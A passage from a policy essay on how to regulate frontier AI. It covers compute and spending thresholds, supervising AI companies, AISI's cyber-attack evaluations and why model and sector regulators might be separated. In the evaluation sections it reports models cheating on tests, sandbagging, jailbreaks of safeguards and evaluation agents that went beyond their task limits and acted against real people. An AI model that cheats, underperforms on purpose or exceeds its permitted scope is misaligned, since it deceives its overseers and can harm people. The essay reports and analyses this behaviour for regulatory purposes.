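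SB 1047's drafters knew about both problems. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024, which would have included efficient small models. The final version dropped this provision and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted more models as prices fell. These changes made the bill less likely to burden harmless models but more likely to miss dangerous ones.

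Lawmakers also have to decide which operations to count when a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, or restarts a training run that failed. If two states decide differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one and not in the other.

Maldonado proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and keep the definition up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. A regulator could run its own tests, but it would first need a way to choose which models to test. Compute seems a reasonable first filter, as long as nobody treats a model's position above or below the threshold as proof that it is dangerous or safe.

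### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying rules based on characteristics of the company. Their proposal would cover only frontier risks, such as models that deceive their developers or enable large cyberattacks, and would leave narrow systems, such as software for processing insurance claims, to other laws.

Their premise is that some dangers of frontier AI don't come from the properties of any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. Risks can also come from combinations of models. If a developer has a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, the two together could pose a danger that neither poses alone.

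Ball and Ramakrishnan next argue that models and uses both make poor triggers for regulation. Besides the problems with compute, developers constantly adjust and combine models, so it is hard to say when a model is new. Uses are a poor trigger because a tendency to deceive may form during training, and the customer can't detect it and may be its victim. Legislators also can't list in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model.

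Companies change slowly, and the law has long experience of supervising them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banking with medicines. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A hosted model is like the financial product because its developer can alter it at any time, while published weights are more like the drug.

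Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and what precautions it had taken. It might also have to report big decisions in between. The duties could stop there or go as far as the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how far they should go, and say they might disagree with each other.

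The Hugging Face breach is the kind of event they had in mind. A duty that began when a model was released would not have covered OpenAI's internal research model, but a regulator supervising the company could have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests and who had authority to stop them. An article in Fortune (2026) also supports continuous supervision, on the grounds that no one-off test can predict what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

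One objection is that companies could split their research spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that any such trick would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that the rule would cover too little. Dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies that spend far less than $1 billion. They admit that they have no very good answer, but suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and argue that the frontier companies would still need supervision. This gap in coverage looks more serious now than when they wrote, given how soon open models have been matching the hacking skills of closed ones.

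Spending is also a proxy, with some of the same faults as compute. A laboratory that finds a much cheaper way to train models could stay below both thresholds. A company trigger has the advantage of covering everything the company makes once it applies. It would have covered o1-mini, assuming OpenAI's spending was over the limit, but it wouldn't cover an equally capable small model from a small company.

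A model regulator is still needed when the company is the trigger. It would still have powers over developers, and it would need people who can run capability evaluations as well as people who can read accounts, inspect security and question management. It wouldn't replace the sector regulators, because a bank that gives its customers bad guidance with Model M may spend nothing on AI research and so fall outside the company-based rules.

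Recent state laws mix the two kinds of trigger. According to Maldonado, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act defines a frontier model by the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but applies its strictest rules only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar language. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, but their example of a trigger was spending, not revenue. A start-up with rich investors could spend billions of dollars on a frontier model before its revenue reached $500 million, so it would meet their test but be exempt from California's strictest rules.

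## What a regulator has to know at each layer

Premise (3) is that judging a model takes different knowledge from judging its uses. Whether that is true depends on what the two jobs involve. Much of the job at the model layer is running capability evaluations. By the end of 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including chemistry and biology. Its tests of hacking ability are a good example of this work.

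### Simulated attacks on a company network

A capability evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which specifies who the attacker is, what they already have and what counts as success. AISI's simplest hacking tests are puzzles in which a model has to find a weakness in one system and use it to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time in April 2026. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

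A real attack combines dozens of such skills, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The attacker starts inside the network, so the test doesn't measure the ability to break in from outside.

The testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, poor tools or too little time. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, which cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. That model completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.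 Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the token limit, so the test probably understated its ability. In July AISI warned that developers and policymakers who rely on cheaper tests may underestimate models, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the April version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* presents the rise as a sign that ability can jump between versions of one model. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because if both versions had a true success rate of about 45%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The newer version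 also solved Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence because no model had solved it before. The April version had failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack the equipment.

Evaluators also need to know how a model got its score, because cheating can raise the score and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, can lower it. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and it has studied ways to detect sandbagging. To catch either, evaluators have to examine what the model did during the test, and a run can be as long as 100 million tokens.

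AISI interprets the scores by comparing models with people. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long an expert would take on tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the leading models' 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

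These figures are less reliable than they look. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. It also caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable. Even under that cap, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could not find their limit. A regulator that wanted to base a legal duty on the time horizon would first have to pay for longer tasks and more human experts.

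### A harder network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulation that it had spent five months building. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI hadn't planted a route for an attacker to find.

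The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the fictional company's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

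A regulator who saw only the success rates would probably misread them. The network had no human defenders. AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems more easily than AISI intended. But AISI also thinks a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve the result, and called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

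The private testing company Irregular had meanwhile reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This needn't contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations attacked different targets. Even at the model layer, evaluators need to know something about deployers, because somebody has to judge which target looks more like the network of a real hospital or bank. Peter Haigh of the NCSC made such a judgement when he called it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He based this partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds in such networks.

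### Safeguards and secrets

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, to measure what the models could do. Finding out whether a criminal with an ordinary account could get the same help takes people who are good at defeating safeguards. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Open models' safeguards have been easier to defeat. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again, and NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks at all.

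When a developer publishes the weights, evaluators also have to check whether a safeguard still works after fine-tuning. AISI studied this for open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found in October 2026 that the filtering worked but that fine-tuning might undo it.

The results of testing a model can be dangerous too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers a proposal to model an American AI regulator on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises brokers. FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset, but tests of frontier models soon will. A regulator with early access to every leading laboratory's models would also be a prime target for spies. If it kept too much secret, it would become something like an intelligence agency without the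 same protections. If it avoided sensitive subjects, the government might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary.

Testing can also do direct harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a hacking evaluation, AI agents it had given internet access had gone beyond the limits of their task and taken action against real people. It paused its riskiest evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the resulting changes, including tighter control of internet access and live monitoring of tests, and says most evaluation work could resume by October. A model regulator that runs such tests itself therefore needs engineers who can contain a model, as well as researchers who can make it perform well.

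### One triage product in two clinics

A medical regulator starts from a much more specific claim, because the company behind the triage product has to say which patients it is for, which condition it detects and what staff should do when it raises an alarm. The regulator then looks for evidence from patients of that kind. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the manufacturer of a new drug first tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease, then studies safety and effectiveness in people who have it. Many of the same principles apply to medical devices. For the triage product, the main evidence would be a comparison of its alarms with doctors' eventual diagnoses.

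Two figures summarise such a comparison. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the product raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the product stays silent. Suppose both are 90%. A nurse who sees an alarm wants to know something else, which is how likely the patient is to have the condition. If *p* is the share of all patients who have it, the share of alarms that are true is

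(sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The answer is about 69% in an emergency department where 20% of patients have the condition, and about 8% in a general clinic where 1% have it.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Emergency department (20% have the condition) | General clinic (1% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 180 | 9 |
| False alarms | 80 | 99 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
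| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 8% |

The same product makes errors at the same rates in both places. The clinic gets more false alarms because nearly all of its patients are well. For the clinic's alarms to be as likely to be correct as the emergency department's, without missing more cases, the product would need a specificity of about 99.6%.

Whether the product is good for the emergency department or the clinic also depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. It misses 20 cases in the emergency department, so a regulator might insist that nurses never send a patient home just because the product raised no alarm. In the clinic it misses only one, but staff must check 108 patients to find nine. That may be worth doing if the condition is deadly and the check is a quick blood test, but it may not be if the check is a painful biopsy. Staff who have seen a dozen false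 alarms in a row may also begin to ignore the alarms.

No capability evaluation of Model M could settle this, because the number of ill patients and the cost of a check depend on the clinic. The calculation is also too simple, because it treats sensitivity and specificity as constant when they often vary between settings. Patients in an emergency department tend to be sicker and so easier to identify, which is one reason regulators want evidence from the right group of patients.

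### Selection rates and suitable advice

An employment regulator can begin with a simple comparison. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer uses Model M to score applicants and interviews 30% of the men but only 21% of the women. The ratio is 0.7, below the four-fifths mark. (President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give low priority to cases that rest on such statistics.)

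Another employer might use the same scores only to reject the weakest applicants, so that 90% of the men and 84% of the women get through, a ratio of 0.93. The same small difference in average scores can produce both outcomes, because it affects the ratio more when the employer takes only the top scorers. Testing the model would reveal the difference in scores, but somebody has to look at each employer's process to learn how many women lost an interview.

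The ratio also doesn't prove discrimination. With few applicants, it could be due to chance, and an employer may be able to show that the scores measure something the job requires. The regulator then has to decide whether that is true and whether another method would have served the employer just as well with less effect on women. For a warehouse job with heavy lifting, those judgments require knowledge of warehouse work.

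For a financial regulator, an accurate answer from Model M can still be a bad one. If the bank's service correctly tells a customer that shares have historically earned more than savings accounts, this may be useful to a 30-year-old with a steady salary but could be ruinous for a retired person who needs the money next year. When a British firm recommends an investment, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules require it to consider whether the recommendation meets the customer's objectives and whether the customer could bear the losses and understands the risks. Supervisors can check this by comparing a sample of recommendations with what the firm knew about each customer. A machine-learning researcher would have no particular advantage at this, except perhaps in choosing a sample that shows how the model's answers vary.

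Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug regulators usually have a good idea in advance of what might go wrong. They know, for example, that many drugs can damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. With frontier AI, people may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone assign them probabilities. A model regulator must therefore be good at searching for problems nobody has described yet. Zero Energy was partly a search of this kind, since AISI didn't know what route, if any, the models would find.

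The contrast is a matter of degree, because triage software can also fail in unexpected ways, and the skill of searching for unknown dangers is immature. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, partly because models soon get top marks on any test and keep changing after testing. This weakens premise (3) a little. A hospital inspector clearly lacks the expertise to evaluate a frontier model, but a new model regulator might not have enough of it either.

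### Audits in layers

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different kind of audit for each of three layers. A governance audit examines the developer, including how it manages risk and who is accountable for what. A model audit examines the trained model before release, for example how well it performs and how easily attackers can manipulate it. An application audit examines whether a product built on the model is lawful and fit for its stated purpose, and what effects it has over time.

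Their most useful point for regulators is that the results of each audit should inform the others. If auditors testing Model M find that it performs badly in Portuguese, a hospital in Lisbon should hear about it before buying the triage product. If auditors of the application find the same error in several hospitals, the developer should look for a cause in the model.

The scheme fits the two layers of regulation fairly well. A model regulator would need the first two kinds of audit, including governance audits, which would provide the company supervision that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. Sector regulators would mostly need the third kind.

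Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, also proposed three layers, but divided them by what the evaluator observes. The first is the capability of the system alone, the second is what happens when people use it, and the third is its effect on wider systems such as the economy or public debate. To study false information, for example, an evaluator could count a model's factual errors, test whether people believe them, and examine whether widespread use damages trust in news. Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing evaluations covered only the first layer.

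This division does not correspond neatly to two regulators. Hong and colleagues observed people using models in a laboratory trial, which puts the trial in Weidinger's second layer, but it was about biological weapons, which are mainly a model regulator's concern. A model regulator therefore needs more than people who can test a model in isolation. Effects on the whole economy may belong to neither a model regulator nor any one sector regulator.

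Since then, AISI has tested models for dangerous abilities and studied how people use chatbots to learn about politics, how well AI can persuade them, and how much it helps workers with common tasks. This work covers more than one of Weidinger's layers, which suggests that a single body can study both a model and its use. But AISI has not had to decide whether a particular hospital should use a particular product.

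### The same specialists in both places

The obvious objection to premise (3) is that the two kinds of knowledge overlap. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons requires biologists. Zero Energy needed people who knew how companies set up their networks. An employment regulator may need a machine-learning specialist to find out why a screening product scores women lower. A medical regulator may need one to judge whether the test patients' records were also in the model's training data, which would make the product look better than it is.

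British sector regulators are already building such skills. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications. DRCF (2026) describes how they compared methods for testing AI tools, with set questions, reference answers and pass marks. The competition regulator built an AI agent that goes through online purchases as a customer would, looking for tricks such as fees that appear only at checkout. The work helped it open investigations into eight businesses and write to a hundred others. The FCA tried something similar with language models and found that people still had to check the results.

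Most of this concerns AI that the regulators use themselves. But someone who can write a fair test for the FCA's own tools could probably also write one for a bank's guidance service, with help from a colleague who knows what good guidance looks like.

The objection is right that both kinds of regulator may need the same experts, but it is less persuasive about the questions those experts have to answer. A virologist evaluating a model's capabilities wants to know whether its advice would get a novice past a difficult step. The same virologist advising a medical regulator might ask whether a product recognises an infection early enough to treat it. Both jobs draw on the same training, but the evidence, the likely mistakes and the colleagues would be different. Premise (3) is easier to defend as a claim about teams than about professions. Each regulator needs a different mix of specialists,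 led by people experienced in the kind of decision it makes.

Regulators have a good reason to share specialists if they need the same ones and there are too few. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and notes that private companies increasingly employ them. The public bodies at the model layer are small. AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. When the European Commission set up its AI Office that month, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. In the United States, Congress provided up to $10 million in the 2024 financial year for the institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FCA, by comparison, has around 5,000 staff and a budget of more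 than £700 million a year, though AI is only a small part of its work.

Pay is an obstacle too. Most salaries in AISI's job adverts have been between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary. This is generous for the British civil service, but leading AI companies can pay several times as much. AISI has still recruited from them, including its chief technology officer, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Some people evidently accept lower pay for early access to models and a say in public policy, but it is unlikely that every medical, employment and financial regulator could attract them.

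If regulators pooled a team, they wouldn't have to compete with each other for experts. A regulator that investigates a few hiring products a year can't keep an expert in model testing busy and would struggle to hold their interest. Ten regulators could share a team that writes tests, reads model transcripts and explains the results, while their own staff decide what the results mean for patients or borrowers. Members of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum report that sharing lessons has already saved them resources.

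Secondments, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation, would let each organisation learn from the other. A nurse from the medical regulator could show AISI's evaluators how staff behave when a product keeps raising false alarms, and an evaluator could teach the medical regulator to be suspicious of a model's first answer. AISI's job adverts already mention staff on secondment (Jobs Radar), and a 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes provides for transfers of experts.

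Regulators can share expertise only to a limited extent, partly because some work at the model layer is secret. An evaluator who has seen a working attack method can't discuss it freely at the medical regulator, and many sector staff would need security clearance to join the most sensitive tests. Staff seconded from AI companies would bring skills that governments lack, but they might soon return to the company they had been testing. A pooled team also can't handle everything at once, so somebody would have to decide what it examines first if a developer wants to release a model next week and a hospital reports that its triage product has started failing to identify sick children.

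## Why two institutions rather than two departments of one

A single AI agency could employ model evaluators alongside nurses, bank examiners and employment lawyers, and its director could decide whose work came first. Premise (5) is that such an agency would regulate both models and their uses badly. The need for different expertise doesn't establish this, since a single hospital employs both surgeons and accountants. Anyone who wants two regulators has to explain why a director responsible for both jobs would neglect one of them.

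### Rewarding the work that shows

One explanation comes from research on pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, have a reason to drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time on creative thinking, which is hard to measure. Critics of such schemes thought a fixed salary would be better, and Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that it sometimes is, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

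A simplified version of their mathematics can describe an AI agency that puts effort *x* into handling complaints and effort *y* into preventing catastrophes. Out of a sense of duty, its staff value each unit of either kind of work at *b*. The government adds a reward of *r* for each unit of complaint work, perhaps through a bigger budget. It can't measure work on catastrophes, so it can't reward it. All this effort costs the staff

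½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*

where *k*, a number between 0 and 1, is larger the more the two tasks compete for the same people's time. The staff add effort to each task until one more unit costs them as much as they gain from it:

*b* + *r* = *x* + *ky*

*b* = *y* + *kx*

Solving these equations for *y* gives

*y* = *b* ÷ (1 + *k*) − *rk* ÷ (1 − *k*²)

The reward *r* appears only with a minus sign, so rewarding complaint work reduces the effort that goes into preventing catastrophes. With *b* = 3 and *k* = 0.5, the results are:

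| Reward for complaint work | Effort on complaints | Effort on catastrophes | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With a reward of 3, the agency stops working on catastrophes, but a minister might well conclude that it has improved because it works 50% harder than it would with no reward.

The best reward depends on what each kind of work is worth. Suppose the public gains *u* from one more unit of complaint work and *v* from one more unit of work on catastrophes. If the government can measure complaint work perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward becomes *r* = *u* − *kv*. If *k* = 0.5 and work on catastrophes is worth twice as much as complaint work, the government should offer no reward for handling complaints, even though handling them is useful and easy to measure.

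Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the measurable tasks without drawing effort away from the rest.

### Ten quiet years

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this theory to American government agencies. Congress can put pressure on agencies by calling their heads to unpleasant hearings, cutting their budgets or taking away some of their powers, rather than by paying a commission. Biber concludes that agencies will do too little about goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen even if an agency wants the same things as Congress and no company has undue influence over it.

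One of his examples is the US Forest Service, which has to both produce timber and protect forests. As timber became more valuable, the Service increasingly reopened areas that it had closed to logging. Partly in response, Congress in 1964 took away the Service's power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Congress can't do this often, because it delegates decisions to agencies to save time.

Success at preventing AI catastrophes would be especially hard to measure. Suppose careless regulation would lead to one catastrophe every 20 years on average, and careful regulation to one every 40 years. If catastrophes occur at random, the chance of a decade without one is about 61% under the careless regulator and 78% under the careful one. A minister could therefore learn very little from ten years without a catastrophe about which kind of regulator she had. But she would hear within weeks if complaints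 about the bank's guidance service were piling up unanswered.

The same difficulty affects officials' careers. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, found that giving an agency several missions weakens its officials' incentives, especially when outsiders don't know which missions the agency is pursuing. The intuition is that an official with disappointing results may lack ability or may have been working on another mission. If outsiders can't tell which, good work does less for her reputation.

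This theory fits AI regulation imperfectly, though. Some of a model regulator's output is easy to count, such as how many models it tests. If the government rewarded it for that number, it would have a reason to run cheap tests, although AISI has found that expensive ones can be the most informative. Sector regulators also have to prevent rare disasters such as bank failures. A separate model regulator would still have competing goals, but handling complaints about banks and hospitals would not be one of them.

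*A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies* (Ting, 2002) identifies conditions under which one agency works better than two. In Ting's theory, the legislature can offer an agency a bonus *B* that it receives only if it succeeds at both tasks. If its chances of success are *p* and *q*, its expected bonus is *Bpq*, so the more likely it is to succeed at one task, the more it gains from working on the other. A legislature may therefore prefer a single agency if, without the bonus, that agency would do less than the legislature wants on both tasks. In other cases separate agencies are better, because neither can spend the other's budget.

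The bonus would probably work poorly for AI catastrophes. If a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, a careless agency would usually avoid one by luck and collect the bonus. Ting also assumes that combining tasks brings no technical savings, but sharing scarce specialists is one of the main attractions of a single AI agency.

### A wall inside the agency

The two workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model have the same employer, so the result supports separate departments at least as directly as separate agencies. Dewatripont and colleagues found that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives, but a single agency can have its officials specialise without splitting up.

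The director of a single agency would answer for both departments and could move staff and money between them. If ministers asked her about complaints every week and about catastrophes once a year, she would have an incentive to favor the department that handles complaints, just as a teacher paid by test scores has an incentive to neglect what the tests don't cover.

A legislature could limit this by giving the model department its own budget and legal duties, and a head whom the director couldn't dismiss. Britain has a similar arrangement for banking, where the Prudential Regulation Authority, which checks whether banks are financially sound, is part of the Bank of England but has its own statutory committee. Each such protection makes a department more like a separate institution, so the disagreement over premise (5) is partly about names. The practical issue is whether an official under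 pressure over complaints can reassign the people who test models.

Legal procedures can also protect a neglected goal. Since 1970 US law has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects before going ahead. According to Biber, agencies such as the Army Corps of Engineers hired environmental specialists to do this work. He thinks such staff can gradually change an agency's culture. A law could require a single AI agency to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before approving a release, which would force it to employ people who could write one. However, the director might still ignore their assessment.

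### Reactors, oil rigs, banks and medicines

Congress has split agencies for reasons like these. The US Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear technology and regulated its safety. Biber recounts that critics claimed the conflict between these two jobs made the agency a poor safety regulator. In 1974 Congress gave the agency's safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and development work to what became the Department of Energy.

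After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator, even after the division. Staff had presumably brought some of their previous outlook with them.

The US government split up its offshore oil regulator after a much worse accident. The Minerals Management Service leased drilling areas, collected royalties and enforced safety rules. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started an enormous oil spill. Within weeks the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory fits this case well, because royalties were easy to count, while a disaster on that scale was rare.

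But the agency had also lacked money and technical expertise, which reorganisation alone could not provide. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that restructuring the new safety bureau had not addressed long-standing deficiencies in its oversight.

The nuclear and oil agencies had each been promoting an industry, or earning money from it, while also policing it. Neither of the proposed AI regulators would combine those roles. These cases are therefore better evidence for keeping AI regulation away from officials who promote AI than for separating one kind of AI regulator from another.

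Financial supervision is a closer comparison. In 1995 Michael Taylor's *Twin Peaks* proposed one British regulator for the stability of the financial system and another for consumer protection, both supervising the same banks. Australia adopted a similar system in 1998. Britain instead gave both jobs to a single Financial Services Authority. After the financial crisis, the agency acknowledged in its report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland that it had concentrated too much on how banks treated customers and too little on whether they were sound. In 2013 Britain divided the work between the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority.

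That is almost what the multitask theory would predict, because complaints about badly sold financial products arrived constantly while large bank failures were rare. But one agency's failure doesn't prove that its structure was the cause. The Netherlands adopted a twin-peaks system in 2002 and still had to rescue large banks in 2008.

American medicine comes closest to regulating a product separately from its use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug and which conditions the company may promote it for. State boards license doctors, who can usually prescribe an approved drug for other conditions as well. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA depends on medical professionals to maintain and enforce their own standards. Insurers also help, because they generally pay only for recognised products and providers.

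This arrangement would be harder to copy for some uses of AI. A doctor can lose her licence for misusing a drug, but a recruiter who uses Model M doesn't need a licence. The medical division also owes much to American history, since states were licensing doctors before the federal government began approving drugs. The division shows that separate bodies can regulate a product and its use, but nobody designed it after comparing it with a single agency.

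### The case for one agency

Andrew Tutt made an early case for a single federal agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). It would classify algorithms, set standards and require approval before companies could sell the most dangerous ones. Because complex and opaque algorithms were appearing in many industries, he wanted to concentrate expertise instead of leaving each existing agency to deal with them separately. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body that would cover both advanced general-purpose models and models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

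A single AI agency would have fewer gaps because it couldn't send people to another regulator. Suppose Model M's public assistant gives someone ruinous advice about his debts, and he complains to two separate regulators. The financial regulator might reply that the developer isn't a financial firm, while the model regulator might reply that bad debt advice isn't a capability risk.

A single agency for all AI regulation would still have to divide responsibilities with other regulators. Suppose one employer rejects a woman because of a biased model and another rejects her because of a biased manager. If the AI agency handled only the case involving the model, two agencies would be interpreting the same discrimination law. If it left both cases to the employment regulator, it would be much closer to a model regulator. Combining all AI regulation in one agency therefore splits the regulation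 of hiring, medicine and finance between that agency and the existing regulators.

A single AI agency would need only one set of lawyers, managers and secure computers, but it wouldn't replace the sector regulators, which governments already pay for and would still need for everything that doesn't involve AI. The realistic choice is between adding a model regulator and adding a larger AI agency that duplicates part of what sector regulators do.

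Biber's objection to splitting agencies is harder to answer. He thinks it would be "just plain silly" to have different agencies manage logging, mining and grazing on the same land. They would have to coordinate constantly, and any agency created to coordinate them would face all the conflicting goals again. Model M presents a somewhat similar problem, because a safeguard that stops it from answering a terrorist's questions about viruses may also affect the hospital that uses the triage product. A developer can soften this conflict by selling the same model with different safeguards to different customers, which is harder to do with land, but somebody would still have to decide which customers get which version.

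Giving one goal to too many agencies is also risky. *Socially Responsible Agencies* (Tirole, 2023) describes central banks, competition authorities and courts all taking on climate change in addition to their main work. Companies then have to guess what each will demand, and "all being accountable may mean that no-one is". Tirole also worries about a single agency with many missions, so his argument favours clear responsibilities more than any particular number of regulators. For AI, this would mean that one named regulator is accountable for catastrophic misuse of Model M, even if others help.

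A regulator that supervises only a handful of companies may also be easy to capture, meaning that it comes to serve them. A model regulator would meet the same few developers all the time, recruit from them and rely on them for technical information. If developers funded it, as brokers fund FINRA, it would depend on them for money too. A combined agency that also heard from patients and job applicants would have more people to challenge it, but its model department would still deal mainly with those few developers.

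Carpenter and Ezell's account of medicines suggests that a regulator can gain independence from its power to approve new products. Drug companies profit more from new products than from old ones, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that decides whether to approve the next one. A model regulator that could block releases would have similar power over developers, who also depend on their newest models. Carpenter and Ezell add that approval may be more feasible when there are few companies, since the regulator can keep track of what they do.

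### When two regulators should do the same job

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should make only one worker responsible for each task. In their theory, holding two workers responsible exposes both to the risk that bad luck or faulty measurement will reduce their pay. But Ting notes an older argument that duplication can protect a government against the failure of one agency.

Two agencies could miss far fewer dangerous faults than one if they fail independently. If each misses a fault 20% of the time, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if both rely on the developer's own safety report, they may miss exactly the same faults. A second review of that report would then add cost without much protection, while a second team running its own tests could be useful.

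Jacob Gersen argued in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) that legislators can also use overlapping powers to make agencies compete, for example by producing better information. One agency can then act when the other has been slow. Tirole describes a similar case in Europe, where the competition authority punished German carmakers for colluding to avoid complying with emissions rules. He thinks the outcome was right but the process was odd, because environmental authorities should have enforced those rules themselves.

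Overlap between the two institutions makes most sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than investigating it twice. A second investigation might be worthwhile before the release of a model that could attack power grids, but investigating every disputed job application twice would probably waste money and could produce contradictory orders. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes coordination as an inevitable challenge when Congress gives powers to multiple agencies.

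### Testing models and punishing developers

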